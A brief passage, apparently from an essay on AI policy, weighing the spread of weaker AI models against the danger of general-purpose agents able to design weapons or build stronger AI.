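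This supporter would also rather slow down than hand anyone such power, and favours spreading today's weaker models widely. So the dispute is mainly about agents that could design a weapon or build a stronger AI, not about giving Ruth an agent that can argue with her landlord. But one general-purpose model may be able to do all three.
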